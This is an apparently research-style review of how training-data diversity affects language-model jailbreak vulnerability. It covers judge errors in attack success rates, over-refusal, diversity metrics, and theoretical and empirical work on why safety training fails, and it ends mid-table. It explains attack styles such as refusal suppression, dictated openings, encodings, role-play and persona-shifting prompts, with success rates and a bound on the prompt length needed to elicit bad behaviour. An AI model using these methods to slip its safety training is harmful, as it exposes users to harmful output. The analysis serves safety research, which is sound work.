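# How training data diversity affects adversarial robustness and jailbreak vulnerability in language models

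## What do data diversity and jailbreak vulnerability mean, and how are they measured?

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, then train it further to follow instructions and decline requests that could lead to harm. People regularly find prompts, called jailbreaks, that get a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Diverse training data might make jailbreaks rarer, because a model trained on many kinds of input is better prepared to recognize a disguised request. It might also make them more common, because the model learns to understand disguised requests that it was never trained to refuse. Relevant studies use "diverse" and "robust" in several senses, and a result about one sense often doesn't apply to another.

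### What data enters at each training stage

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. Developers collect web pages, books, computer code and other text, up to trillions of words, and adjust the model's parameters until it predicts this text well. They choose the sources, filter out unwanted material, remove duplicates and set the proportions of the mix. These choices make up a data recipe. The resulting base model can continue almost any kind of text and does not reliably refuse anything.

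Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which much of the literature calls instruction tuning, trains a model on example prompts, each paired with the response the developers want. These examples can include harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with proper answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which a person or another model has marked as better. Training raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, while limiting how far the model drifts from a frozen earlier copy. When the prompt is a harmful request, the better response is a refusal and the worse one is a helpful answer. Safety training is the part of these later stages that teaches a model to decline harmful requests and answer harmless ones.

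Downstream fine-tuning happens after safety training. A hospital might train the model further on clinical questions, or a software company on its own code. These datasets are usually small and narrow, and many contain no safety examples.

A claim about data diversity needs to specify the training stage. For example, including forty languages in the pretraining corpus affects what a model can understand, while including them in the safety-training set affects what it has practice in refusing. Coverage is the share of the inputs a model can understand that are represented in its safety training. When a model can understand inputs that its safety training doesn't cover, researchers call this mismatched generalisation.

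### Small perturbations and disguised requests

Research on adversarial inputs predates chatbots and developed largely around image classifiers. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 77 papers, describes the standard case, in which an attacker alters a picture of a stop sign so slightly that a person sees no difference, but the classifier labels it as a speed-limit sign. Researchers limit the alteration by requiring $\lVert x' - x \rVert \le \varepsilon$, where $x$ is the original input, $x'$ is the altered one and $\varepsilon$ is the largest distance allowed between them. The distance can be the number of changed pixels, the total size of the changes, or the size of the largest single change. Standard accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under attack.

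Jailbreaks have no such limit. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, a public benchmark of attacks and defences, define the attacker's task as finding any prompt $P$ for which

$$\text{JUDGE}(\text{LLM}(P), G) = \text{True},$$

where $G$ is the harmful goal and the judge decides whether the model's output meets it. $P$ can be any sequence of text of any length. It might be the original request with a computer-generated string of characters on the end, which resembles the older kind of attack, or it might be a complete rewrite: a piece of role-play, a translation into a language with little training data, a rephrasing. These general ways of framing a harmful request are attack styles.

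Adversarial robustness (how well a model keeps its intended behaviour on inputs chosen to make it fail) is also much harder to measure for language models than for image classifiers. An altered stop sign is still a stop sign, but whether a model's reply to a disguised request is harmful enough to count as a failure is a matter of judgement. This difference is a reason to be careful when applying image results to language models. Xiong and colleagues warn that most of the experiments they reviewed used only images and may not carry over to other domains.

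### Attack success rates depend on the judge

Researchers usually measure jailbreak vulnerability by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack prompts that produce a response judged harmful or non-refusing. A person or another language model may judge the response, or it may be checked against a list of refusal phrases.

The attack success rate (ASR) depends on which responses the judge counts as successful attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automated judges, had human labellers grade responses from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance) and treated level 3 (partial compliance) and above as harmful. In a hypothetical set of 100 responses, 55 are at level 1, 15 at level 2, 14 at level 3, 10 at level 4 and 6 at level 5. For the same responses, the ASR is 30% under a lenient judge that counts partial compliance as success, and 6% under a strict judge that counts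 only full compliance.

Judges also make clear mistakes. Chao and colleagues compared six of them with the majority vote of three experts on 300 prompts and responses. Simple phrase-matching agreed with the experts 56% of the time and flagged 64.2% of the harmless responses as harmful. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, flagged only 9% of the harmless responses but missed 60.9% of the harmful ones. The general-purpose model Llama-3-70B, given a special prompt, performed best and agreed with the experts 90.7% of the time.

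Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the formula that connects such errors to the reported figure. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, TPR the share of harmful responses that the judge catches and FPR the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags, then the expected result is

$$\mathbb{E}(\text{ASR}) = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

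If 30% of a batch of responses were truly harmful and the error rates from *JailbreakBench* applied, phrase-matching would give an ASR of about 72% and Llama Guard about 18%.

Using the same judge for every model does not solve the problem, because its errors may differ from model to model. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both have a true success rate of 0.5, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. It misses more harm in one model's responses and raises more false alarms on the other's, so the measured rates are 0.46 and 0.6. This matters for research on training data because two models trained on different data will probably write differently, and a judge that handles one style better than the other can produce a gap in ASR even when the models are equally safe.

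*A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests that the problem is common. It compared automated judges with 6,642 human labels across several attacks and four open models, and found that the judges were on average only slightly more accurate than chance. Their accuracy would look better over a whole test run, because people labelled only responses that an automated judge had already scored as harmful, which excluded the easy refusals. But those flagged responses are the ones counted as successes in an ASR. The paper also found that attacks that generate many candidate responses owe a disproportionate share of their apparent success to responses the judge wrongly flagged as harmful.

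ASR also depends on the number of attempts. It may count one response per harmful request, or it may count a request as a success if any of several hundred responses succeeds. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that a request with a 1% chance of success on a single try has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. When they gave Llama 2 7B Chat 160 requests 50 times each, with no jailbreak technique but at a setting that makes its output highly random, the ASR was 83%. An earlier evaluation with the same requests had reported 31% for a single try, though it used a different judge. Some of the requests were also barely harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the ten requests in the political activities category clearly violated the policy it was meant to test.

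### Over-refusal

A model that refuses every request has an ASR of zero but is useless. Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of asking how to "kill" a Python process, which is an ordinary way to stop a stuck program. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that a model refuses. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) names XSTest and OR-Bench as dedicated benchmarks, both built from harmless prompts that sound risky, and measures over-refusal together with harmful compliance. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) adds partial refusal as a category between full compliance and full refusal, since a model can also fail a user by answering only part of a question.

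*JailbreakBench* pairs each of its 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic. Vicuna, an open chat model from 2023, refused 9% of the harmless requests, while Llama-2 refused more than 60%. An attack that uses a second language model to refine its prompts succeeded against Vicuna 69% of the time and never against Llama-2. Some of Llama-2's advantage in attack success rate (ASR) may therefore reflect a general reluctance to answer rather than better training. Even so, an attack that combined a hand-written template with random search succeeded against Llama-2 90% of the time. Both models are old now, but it is still useful to report ASR together with the refusal rate on harmless requests.

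### Measures of data diversity

The survey *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) found no generally accepted measure of how diverse a set of instructions is. Researchers have since proposed more measures but have not agreed on one.

Counting is the simplest approach: the number of sources, languages, topics or attack styles in a dataset. *Diversity Measurement and Subset Selection for Instruction Tuning Datasets* describes earlier work as relying on rough proxies of this sort, such as the number of tasks. A count says nothing about balance. A corpus with four languages in equal parts and a corpus that is 97% English with 1% each of three others both score four. Entropy separates them:

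$$H = -\sum_{k} p_k \log p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of the data in category $k$. With natural logarithms the even corpus scores 1.39 and the lopsided one 0.17.

Lexical measures look at wording. Self-BLEU borrows a score from machine translation, BLEU, which measures how many of the short word sequences in one text also occur in a set of reference texts. For a dataset $X$ of $n$ texts,

$$\text{Self-BLEU}(X) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{BLEU}(x_i,\ X \setminus \{x_i\}),$$

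so each text is scored against all the others, and a high average means a repetitive dataset. The weakness is that ten paraphrases of a single request can look varied.

Embedding measures try to get at meaning. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model assigns to a text, such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The mean pairwise distance is

$$D(A) = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\bigl(1-\cos(e_i,e_j)\bigr),$$

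where $e_i$ is the embedding of item $i$ and the cosine is close to 1 for similar texts. The formula treats all pairs alike, and *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) notes that far-apart pairs can dominate the total while differences between near neighbours hardly register. Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, have a striking instance. They built sets of 10,000 examples that contained only 100 distinct ones, and these scored 0.634 on a cosine-distance measure, exactly the same as sets drawn at random from the full pool.

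The facility-location score takes its name from the problem of siting warehouses so that every customer has one nearby. Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Data Diversity Matters for Robust Instruction Tuning*, define it for a selected set $A$ from a larger corpus $V$ as

$$d(A)=\sum_{v\in V}\max_{a\in A}\text{sim}(a,v).$$

The formula sums each corpus item's similarity to the selected example most like it. A high score means that most items in the corpus have a close match among the selected examples.

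These last two measures can rank the same sets in opposite orders. For example, a corpus might have ten prompts on a line from 0 to 10, with one prompt at 0, four at 4, four at 6 and one at 10. The similarity of two prompts is 1 minus a tenth of the distance between them, and each training set contains two of the prompts.

| Selected set | Mean pairwise distance | Facility-location score |
|---|---|---|
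| The prompts at 0 and 10 | 10 | 2 × 1 + 8 × 0.6 = 6.8 |
| One prompt at 4 and one at 6 | 2 | 8 × 1 + 2 × 0.6 = 9.2 |

The outlying pair is five times as diverse by distance but clearly less diverse by facility location. Yang and colleagues found the same reversal in real data. They compared a method that repeatedly adds the example farthest from those already chosen with one that optimises facility location. The first method scored higher on cosine distance (0.746 against 0.629) but lower on facility location (2.73 against 2.99).

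The choice between facility location and mean distance matters for jailbreaks because facility location gives most weight to regions where the corpus has many items, while an attacker can pick an input from a region that ordinary users rarely visit. Mean distance rises when a dataset includes such rare material, but it can also be high for a dataset with large gaps in the middle. Both measures depend on what the embedding captures. If it mostly reflects topic, a thousand harmful requests on different subjects, all asked bluntly, will look very diverse even though they contain a single attack style. Some safety datasets address this by measuring several dimensions of diversity separately, as TRIDENT does with three.

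Yang and colleagues also tested which diversity measures predict a model's performance after training. They fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B on 53 datasets of equal size and correlated eleven existing measures with the results. Two measures of vocabulary richness had weak negative correlations, around −0.3. Cosine distance and facility location had correlations of 0.76 and 0.77, but these fell to 0.51 and 0.08 on a second model, Qwen-2.5-7B. Their own measure, NovelSum, which gives extra weight to an example's nearest neighbours and to crowded regions of the data, reached 0.97 on LLaMA and 0.90 on Qwen. All these figures concern general instruction following, so it would be a mistake to use them to choose a measure for safety research.

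### Diversity, volume, quality and complexity

Datasets that differ in diversity usually differ in other ways, such as volume (the number of examples or words), quality (how accurate, well written and correctly labelled each example is) and complexity (how demanding each example is). *D3* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a method for choosing instruction-tuning data, uses diversity, difficulty and dependability as separate criteria.

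Suppose one team trains a model on 10,000 refusals from a single source and another on 100,000 refusals from ten sources, and the second model resists more jailbreaks. The improvement may come from the extra sources or from the extra 90,000 examples. The number of examples is a plausible explanation because Xiong and colleagues report that training a robust classifier takes more samples than training one that is merely accurate. No analysis of those two models can separate the explanations without a third model, trained on 10,000 examples spread over the ten sources. Even this comparison has a drawback, because each of the ten sources would supply only a tenth as many examples as the single source did.

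Bukharin and colleagues designed their experiment around this problem. Their method, quality-diversity instruction tuning (QDIT), builds a training set one example at a time and at each step adds the example $a$ with the highest value of

$$f(a \mid A,\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,d(a \mid A) + \alpha\, q(a),$$

where $d(a \mid A)$ is the gain in facility-location score from adding $a$ to the set $A$ chosen so far, $q(a)$ is a quality rating from another model, and $\alpha$ (here a weight, unrelated to the success rate above) sets the balance. From each large pool they selected 10,000 examples in three ways: at random, by quality alone, and by QDIT. Selection by quality alone made the data less diverse than random selection did, so a study that simply picks "the best" data changes both properties at once.

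Comparing QDIT with quality-only selection is informative because the two sets are equal in size and the QDIT set's average quality can be no higher, so any gain is hard to attribute to volume or quality. Across five datasets, QDIT raised the average score from a reward model, which rates response quality, by 1.5%. It raised the average over the worst-scoring 10% of instructions by 5.2%. On one of the three large pools, however, QDIT did slightly worse than quality-only selection in head-to-head comparisons on the hardest prompts. Bukharin and colleagues also found that using more than 50,000 examples brought little benefit and could lower the worst-case score, probably because the average quality of the data fell as the set grew.

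The "robust" in their paper's title refers to that worst 10%. The test prompts were ordinary instructions from public evaluation sets, and the failures were poor answers, such as a reply that merely repeated the user's requirements for a short video. Work on instruction tuning commonly uses "robust" this way, to describe a model that does acceptably on the tasks it handles worst. Nobody in the experiment tried to make the model misbehave. A model could improve on this measure while becoming easier to jailbreak, since following a wider range of instructions well includes following harmful ones.

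## Why could broader data both protect a model and expose it?

The mathematical argument that more data protects a model comes from work on classifiers. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that a dataset large enough for good ordinary accuracy can be far too small for good accuracy under attack. If jailbreaks are a failure of this kind, more training data should make them rarer. The argument that broader data exposes a model comes from work on language models and is based on gaps in what their safety training covers.

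### The sample-size argument

In the model that Schmidt and colleagues analysed, an input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers and belongs to one of two equally likely classes, $y = +1$ or $y = -1$. An unknown list $\theta$ describes the typical member of the first class, and $-\theta$ the typical member of the second. Each actual input is the typical member plus random noise:

$$x = y\,\theta + \sigma g,$$

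where $g$ is a list of independent draws from a standard normal distribution and $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. The length of $\theta$ is $\sqrt{d}$, which makes its entries about 1 in size, and $\sigma$ can be as large as a constant times $d^{1/4}$. For $d = 10{,}000$, $d^{1/4}$ is 10, so the noise in each number can be several times the signal. No single number reveals much about the class, but 10,000 weak clues together reveal it almost perfectly.

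A learner can use those clues after seeing a single labelled example. It multiplies the example by its label to get a list of weights, $w = yx$, and classifies a new input $x'$ by the sign of $w \cdot x'$. Suppose every entry of $\theta$ is 1 or −1 and $\sigma$ is 5. For inputs from the first class, the score $w \cdot x'$ averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the rule almost never misclassifies them.

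If an attacker can change each number in the input by up to $\varepsilon$, the best attack pushes every number against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by $\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$. Weights learned from one example are mostly noise, and they are large, about 4 each in absolute value, or 40,700 in total. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$, the attack takes about 10,200 off a score that averages 10,000, so the rule fails on about half of all inputs. Random noise in the weights does little harm on ordinary inputs because its effects mostly cancel out, but the attack makes them all lower the score.

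Averaging $n$ examples shrinks the noise in each weight by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, so the noise falls to the size of the signal when $n$ is about $\sigma^2$, which is of order $\sqrt{d}$. Schmidt and colleagues proved that averaging gives a robust classifier once $n$ reaches a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$, for values of $\varepsilon$ up to 1/4, and that no learning method can do much better. If $n$ is below a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$, the expected error under attack is close to one half, because so few examples leave enough uncertainty about $\theta$ for a permitted change to make the two classes look alike.

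For $d = 10{,}000$, treating $\varepsilon$ as fixed and ignoring constants, robustness takes about 100 examples where ordinary accuracy takes 1. In a particular case, the constants can matter a good deal. With $\sigma = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.25$, for example, averaging ten examples is enough for robustness. The theorem establishes how the ratio grows with $d$, so at $d = 1{,}000{,}000$ the ratio would be about 1,000 to 1.

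The gap disappears in some settings. Schmidt and colleagues also studied a model in which every number in the input is either +1 or −1. Rounding each number to the nearer of these values undoes any change smaller than 1, so a classifier that rounds first again needs only one example. Xiong and colleagues review a later result by Bhattacharjee and others, in which the gap also disappears for linear classifiers when the two classes are far apart relative to the change the attacker may make.

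Experiments on images broadly agree with the theory. On more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, ordinary accuracy levelled off with far fewer training images than accuracy under attack did. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a network learned to classify its training images correctly even under attack, but it classified only 47% of new images correctly under attack. Handwritten digits resemble the second model because they are nearly black and white, and adding a fixed rounding-like layer at the start of the network reduced the number of training images needed for them.

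### How much of this applies to varied text?

The theorem is about the number of examples, not their variety. All of the examples come from one distribution, and each helps because it is another noisy measurement of the same $\theta$. Text in a new language or genre may measure something else. Suppose one list of features, $\theta_1$, marks a harmful request in plain English, and another, $\theta_2$, marks it inside role-play. A thousand plain requests determine $\theta_1$ precisely but provide no information about $\theta_2$ except where the two lists overlap.

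Xiong and colleagues report that adversarial examples for classifiers commonly lie in regions where training data is sparse. If a developer spreads a fixed number of examples over more kinds of input, each region has less data, so the model may gain coverage but lose robustness in the regions already covered.

The attacks also differ in scale, since the theorem covers only small numeric changes and a jailbreak may be a complete rewrite. An attacker alters an image to make a classifier err, but uses a jailbreak to get a language model to use an ability it already has. A model that understands a disguised request is therefore a better target than one that misreads it.

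A more limited protective argument does fit language models. If safety training presents the same harmful goal in many framings, the framing no longer predicts whether the model should refuse, but the goal still does. Broad pretraining could also help. A model trained on the same ideas in many languages and registers may represent each idea similarly across them, and a refusal learned in one form would then carry over to the others. The Gaussian model provides no evidence for or against this transfer.

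### Mismatched generalisation and competing objectives

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why safety training fails. The first is mismatched generalisation, which they trace to pretraining data being larger and more diverse than safety data. When a request comes in a form that safety training missed, such as obfuscated text, an unusual output format or a less common language, the model uses its general skill at following instructions to answer a request it would refuse in plain English.

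The second reason, competing objectives, can apply even when the input is familiar. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. An attacker can write a prompt in ordinary English that brings these aims into conflict, for instance by restricting the form of the reply so that a refusal would both disobey the instructions and be an unlikely continuation. The model then cannot meet all three aims, and sometimes it complies with the harmful request.

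Wei and colleagues tested the second idea with paired prompts on GPT-4, using 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming (deliberate attack testing). Instructions that ruled out the usual wording of a refusal succeeded on 25% of the requests, while the opposite instructions succeeded on none. Dictating an enthusiastic opening for the reply succeeded on 22%, compared with 6% for a neutral greeting. These percentages amount to eight requests against zero and seven against two, so the first difference is fairly convincing and the second is only suggestive.

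Adding safety examples in the neglected forms should reduce mismatched generalisation, at least in those forms. But Wei and colleagues argue that competing objectives come from what training rewards, not from the dataset or the size of the model. If so, more varied data would do little about them. They cite InstructGPT, a predecessor of GPT-4, whose training objective penalised the model for moving away from its earlier behaviour. The most successful single attack in the study exploited both failures and worked on 94% of the 32 requests with GPT-4 and 81% with Anthropic's Claude v1.3.

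Wei and colleagues' argument about scale most clearly explains how broad pretraining might expose a model. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not follow requests written in a common text encoding, so attackers could not use the encoding against it. GPT-4 could follow them, and applied fewer safeguards to them than to plain text. But role-play attacks worked much better on GPT-3.5 Turbo than on GPT-4, so the newer model was not weaker in every respect. Some of its new weaknesses existed only because it was more capable. Wei and colleagues conclude that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, a condition they call safety-capability parity.

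All of this evidence is indirect. The companies had not published these models' training data, so Wei and colleagues could not check which inputs safety training had covered. They inferred gaps in coverage from successful attacks, but attacks can succeed for other reasons. The models also differed in size and safety training as well as pretraining data. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) keeps their two categories but adds a third, lack of robustness, so the original two may not account for every jailbreak.

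### A toy calculation of coverage

Some simple arithmetic shows why the number of input forms could matter so much. The numbers here are invented. Suppose a model understands $k$ forms of input, and for a given harmful request each form is protected with probability 0.99, independently of the rest. An attacker who can try every form fails only if all of them hold, which has probability

$$0.99^{k}.$$

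The overall probability is 0.61 with 50 forms and 0.13 with 200. The model is as safe in any single form as before, but it has more forms to defend. To keep the overall probability at 0.99 with 200 forms, each would need protection of about 0.99995. Unequal protection lowers the overall probability further. If one of the 50 forms has protection of only 0.5, the overall probability drops from 0.61 to about 0.31.

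The calculation depends almost entirely on assuming that the forms fail independently, which is false whenever refusal transfers between forms. Suppose the model refuses because it recognises the goal of a request, and it recognises that goal equally well however the request is phrased. The 200 forms then hold or fail together, and the probability that all of them hold is 0.99. If the forms instead fall into ten independent families, and the members of each family hold or fail together, the probability is $0.99^{10}$, or about 0.90. The result therefore depends on how many forms can fail separately, and broad pretraining could raise or lower that number. A new language adds a form, but it may also help the model to represent requests by meaning, which makes the existing forms more likely to hold or fail together.

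The figures in *Jailbroken* allow a rough check of whether different attacks fail on the same requests. Wei and colleagues ran their three strongest attacks on 317 further requests. On GPT-4 the attacks failed on 7%, 14% and 14% of them. If the failures were independent, all three attacks would fail together on about 0.1% of the requests, or less than one. They actually failed together on about 4%, or roughly 13 requests, which suggests that GPT-4 resisted some requests however the attacker disguised them. On Claude v1.3 one attack never worked, and the other two failed on 13% and 11%. If those two failed independently, both would fail on 1.4% of the requests, close to the observed 1%. The results show some shared protection against the attacks in GPT-4 and no sign of it in Claude v1.3, but three attacks with overlapping ingredients are weak evidence for a general conclusion.

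### Harmful responses that survive safety training

According to the coverage argument, vulnerability is a gap that more safety data could in principle close. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) argue in *Mission Impossible* that jailbreaks would remain possible even with that data, because safety training makes harmful responses less likely but doesn't remove them.

One framework for analyzing jailbreaks splits every prompt into a concept and a query. The concept is the information the user wants, such as a tutorial on making a cake, and the query is the wording that asks for it. In this framework, the concept alone determines the set of possible responses, and the query only changes how probable each response is. An attacker may change the query but not the concept, so the attack has to be in the wording.

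Their first result concerns pretraining. Let $h$ be the share of prompts in the corpus that have a harmful concept. They measure how well a model imitates the corpus by total variation distance, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and 1 when they have no outcomes in common. With high probability, the model's average distance from the corpus on harmful prompts is at most

$$\frac{1}{h}\left(\hat{R} + \varrho\right),$$

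where $\hat{R}$ is the average distance on the training prompts and $\varrho$ is an allowance for the limited size of the corpus, which shrinks as the number of prompts grows. In other words, a model that imitates its corpus well will also imitate the harmful part of it. More data does here what it did in the Gaussian model, which is to let the model learn the distribution more accurately, but this distribution includes harmful answers.

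The bound weakens as harmful text becomes rare. If $\hat{R} + \varrho$ is 0.02 and a tenth of the prompts are harmful, the distance on harmful prompts is at most 0.2, so imitation is close. If only one prompt in a hundred is harmful, the bound is 2, which rules nothing out because the distance cannot exceed 1. The theorem then no longer guarantees imitation, but this doesn't show that filtering works.

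The second result bears the title "Jailbreak is unavoidable", and it needs several more assumptions:

- After safety training, the model still gives some probability to the harmful responses it learned in pretraining.
- By rewording the query, the attacker can shift the model's distribution over responses by a certain distance towards the harmful ones.
- The attack counts as a success once the total probability of harmful responses passes a small threshold, since the attacker can simply ask many times.

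Under these assumptions, the probability that a jailbreak exists is at least

$$1 - \gamma\,(1 - \Phi(a)).$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $a$ grows with the attacker's reach and with the number of harmful responses relative to safe ones. The factor $\gamma$ measures how strongly training concentrates models in the part of the safe region that the attacker cannot move them out of, relative to an even spread over all possible distributions.

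The theorem's bound depends on how far safety training moves a model from a randomly chosen distribution. For example, if a request has 1,000 possible responses, 100 of them harmful, a distribution chosen uniformly at random gives the harmful responses about 10% of the total probability. Almost no such distribution gives them less than the threshold of 1%, so if safety training produced models at random, nearly all of them would be unsafe. But safety training is designed to produce a model very different from a random one, such as one that gives 99.9% of its probability to a few refusals. In that case $\gamma$ is enormous, and the bound can fall below zero and rule nothing out. Su and colleagues say that their result holds as long as training has not concentrated the model in an extremely safe region. Whether real safety training does so is an empirical question, so "unavoidable" is a stronger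 word than the theorem supports.

The theorem also depends heavily on its second assumption, that an attacker's rewording moves the model a given distance in the harmful direction. It does not derive that distance from anything about language or training data, and better safety training might shorten it.

Su and colleagues also consider variety among responses, which the coverage argument leaves out. A corpus may contain a great many ways of answering a single harmful request, while safety datasets contain comparatively few ways of declining it. On this view, safety data should include varied safe responses as well as varied harmful prompts. Su and colleagues doubt that people could ever write enough safe responses by hand to match the harmful ones, so they propose changing the training objective instead.

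### Changing the reference model's prompt

Their proposal starts from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce responses that people would rate highly. The standard objective for a prompt $x$ is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,e)] - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p(x)\,\|\,p_{\text{SFT}}(x)\bigr),$$

where $r$ is the reward for response $e$, $p$ is the model in training and $p_{\text{SFT}}$ is a frozen copy from after supervised fine-tuning. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, measures how far the first distribution has moved from the second, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for moving. The penalty keeps the model fluent and helpful. For a harmful prompt, though, the frozen copy still gives some probability to harmful answers, and the penalty pulls the new model back towards them.

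Su and colleagues therefore change one term. When $x$ is harmful, they compare the model with the frozen copy's behaviour on a safer version of the prompt, which adds a sentence asking for an ethical response. They leave harmless prompts unchanged. The same change works with DPO, and the experiments use that version.

On HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests and attacks, the average ASR over eleven kinds of attack was 42.0% after ordinary DPO and 37.0% after the modified version. On 100 requests from AdvBench, another benchmark, the ASR fell from 28.4% to 20.9%. The model scored 6.3 on a test of general helpfulness before either kind of training, 6.8 after ordinary DPO and 6.6 after the modified version. Adding the safety sentence to every prompt, harmful or not, made the model less safe.

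Both models learned from the same preference data, so greater variety cannot explain the gain. The gain supports the idea that part of the problem lies in the training objective, in line with Wei and colleagues' argument about competing objectives. However, the effect is modest, and more than a third of the HarmBench attacks still succeeded.

Loosening the penalty altogether would put useful abilities at risk, because the penalty preserves those too. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the best possible trade-off between reward and KL divergence and tests it on datasets that include one for safety. The simple method of generating several responses and keeping the best comes close to that limit. If this holds generally, better training methods can add little while the reference model stays the same, and changing the reference model is one of the few remaining options.

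### Prompts that bring out one part of the training data

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion a year earlier by a different route, and theirs has a more direct link to the sources of a corpus. They treat a language model as a mixture of two components:

$$P = \pi P_{-} + (1-\pi) P_{+}.$$

$P_{-}$ is the component that behaves badly in some respect, $P_{+}$ is the component that behaves well, and $\pi$ is the weight of $P_{-}$ before the user types anything. We can think of the components as the writing styles of different training sources, such as abusive forums for $P_{-}$ and polite reference works for $P_{+}$.

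A prompt acts as evidence about which component the text comes from. Each sentence typical of $P_{-}$ multiplies the odds in its favour by roughly $e^{\beta}$, where $\beta$ measures how easy it is to tell the two components apart. With enough such sentences the model continues as $P_{-}$ would, however small $\pi$ was at the start. Wolf and colleagues proved that a prompt of

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\pi} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta} + \ln 4\right)$$

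sentences is enough to bring the model's behaviour to within $\delta$ of the bad component's, on a scale from −1 to 1.

Because of the logarithm, reducing the bad component's weight only slightly increases the prompt length an attacker needs. Take $\beta = 5$, the low end of the paper's estimates for Llama models, and $\delta = 0.1$. A weight of one in a million gives a length of 3.5 sentences, and a weight of one in a billion gives 4.9. Making the bad behaviour a thousand times rarer therefore adds only about 1.4 sentences. A developer who dilutes harmful text with a lot of varied harmless text should expect a similarly small benefit. The theorem stops applying only when the weight is exactly zero.

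The value of $\beta$ matters more because it divides the whole expression. For the two behaviours tested, Wolf and colleagues found it about five times larger in a Llama 2 model after RLHF than before. They conjecture that RLHF makes bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct, and therefore easier to elicit. If we ignore the two smaller terms, a weight of 1% with $\beta = 4$ gives a length of 1.2 sentences. If training cuts the weight to one in a billion but raises $\beta$ to 20, the length is 1.0, so the lower weight has given no added protection. Broader pretraining might have a comparable effect if it adds sources with a very recognisable style, though Wolf and colleagues did not vary the corpus to test this.

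In their main experiment, Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B Chat to display the bad behaviour and used text from the copy to prompt the original. The original lost its good behaviour after about three sentences, close to the figure they had estimated from the theory. A protective instruction at the start of the conversation delayed this by about one sentence. The behaviours were disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, measured by the statements a model would make, so the test shows that long prompts can change a model's persona, but not that they defeat refusals of dangerous requests. Wolf and colleagues also acknowledge that the fine-tuned copy is only a stand-in for a real component of the model, because there is no way to extract one.

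The theorem assumes that the bad component behaves badly after any prompt and stays distinguishable from the good component however long the text becomes. Real text is less clear-cut, since a forum full of abuse also contains apologies and arguments against abuse, and a prompt in its style could lead to any of these.

### How far do the impossibility results reach?

Wolf and colleagues and Su and colleagues both assume that safety training leaves harmful behaviour with some probability above zero. This is hard to deny, but it would also be true of a model whose corpus contained nothing harmful, because language models of the usual kind give every possible continuation some probability, however tiny. A nonzero probability therefore cannot by itself distinguish a risky data recipe from a safe one. The practical questions are how small the probability is and how much effort an attacker needs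 to raise it. Wolf and colleagues address the second question with their bound on prompt length, and they note that limiting prompt length could in theory serve as a defence.

Both theories also leave out the filters that companies place around a model to screen prompts and outputs. In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) extend the argument to models with such filters. They tested a range of current models with filters that examine several candidate responses, and gradually increased the number of candidates. The measured rate of harmful output fell, then levelled off above zero for every model and filter. They interpret this as a minimum rate that filtering cannot reduce further.

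However, they identified harmful output by keywords, which can also flag safe responses. If the keywords wrongly flagged 5% of safe responses, a perfectly safe system would have a measured harm rate of 5%. The levelling-off is therefore weak evidence of remaining harm unless people check the flagged responses.

*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) bases its proof on conflicting requirements rather than leftover probability. It treats the model's internal response to an input as a very smooth (real-analytic) function. Two such functions that agree throughout one small region must agree everywhere in the connected space around it. So if the behaviours required on harmful and harmless inputs follow different functions, no single setting of the model's parameters can match both exactly.

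The proof only rules out meeting both requirements exactly. A smooth S-shaped curve can stay extremely close to 0 on one side and 1 on the other without ever equalling either, and a model could likewise come as close as anyone would need to both requirements. The proof doesn't establish how large the remaining error has to be or whether an attacker could find it. It fits the common experience that safety and helpfulness conflict, but it gives no reason to expect that broader data would make the conflict better or worse.

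### What each argument predicts

The arguments differ mainly over where diversity is added, and less over whether it is good. The table shows what each argument implies when only the pretraining corpus changes and when only the safety data changes. Most of these implications are inferred from the arguments and were not tested in the papers.

| Argument | Broader pretraining, same safety data | Broader safety data |
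|---|---|---|
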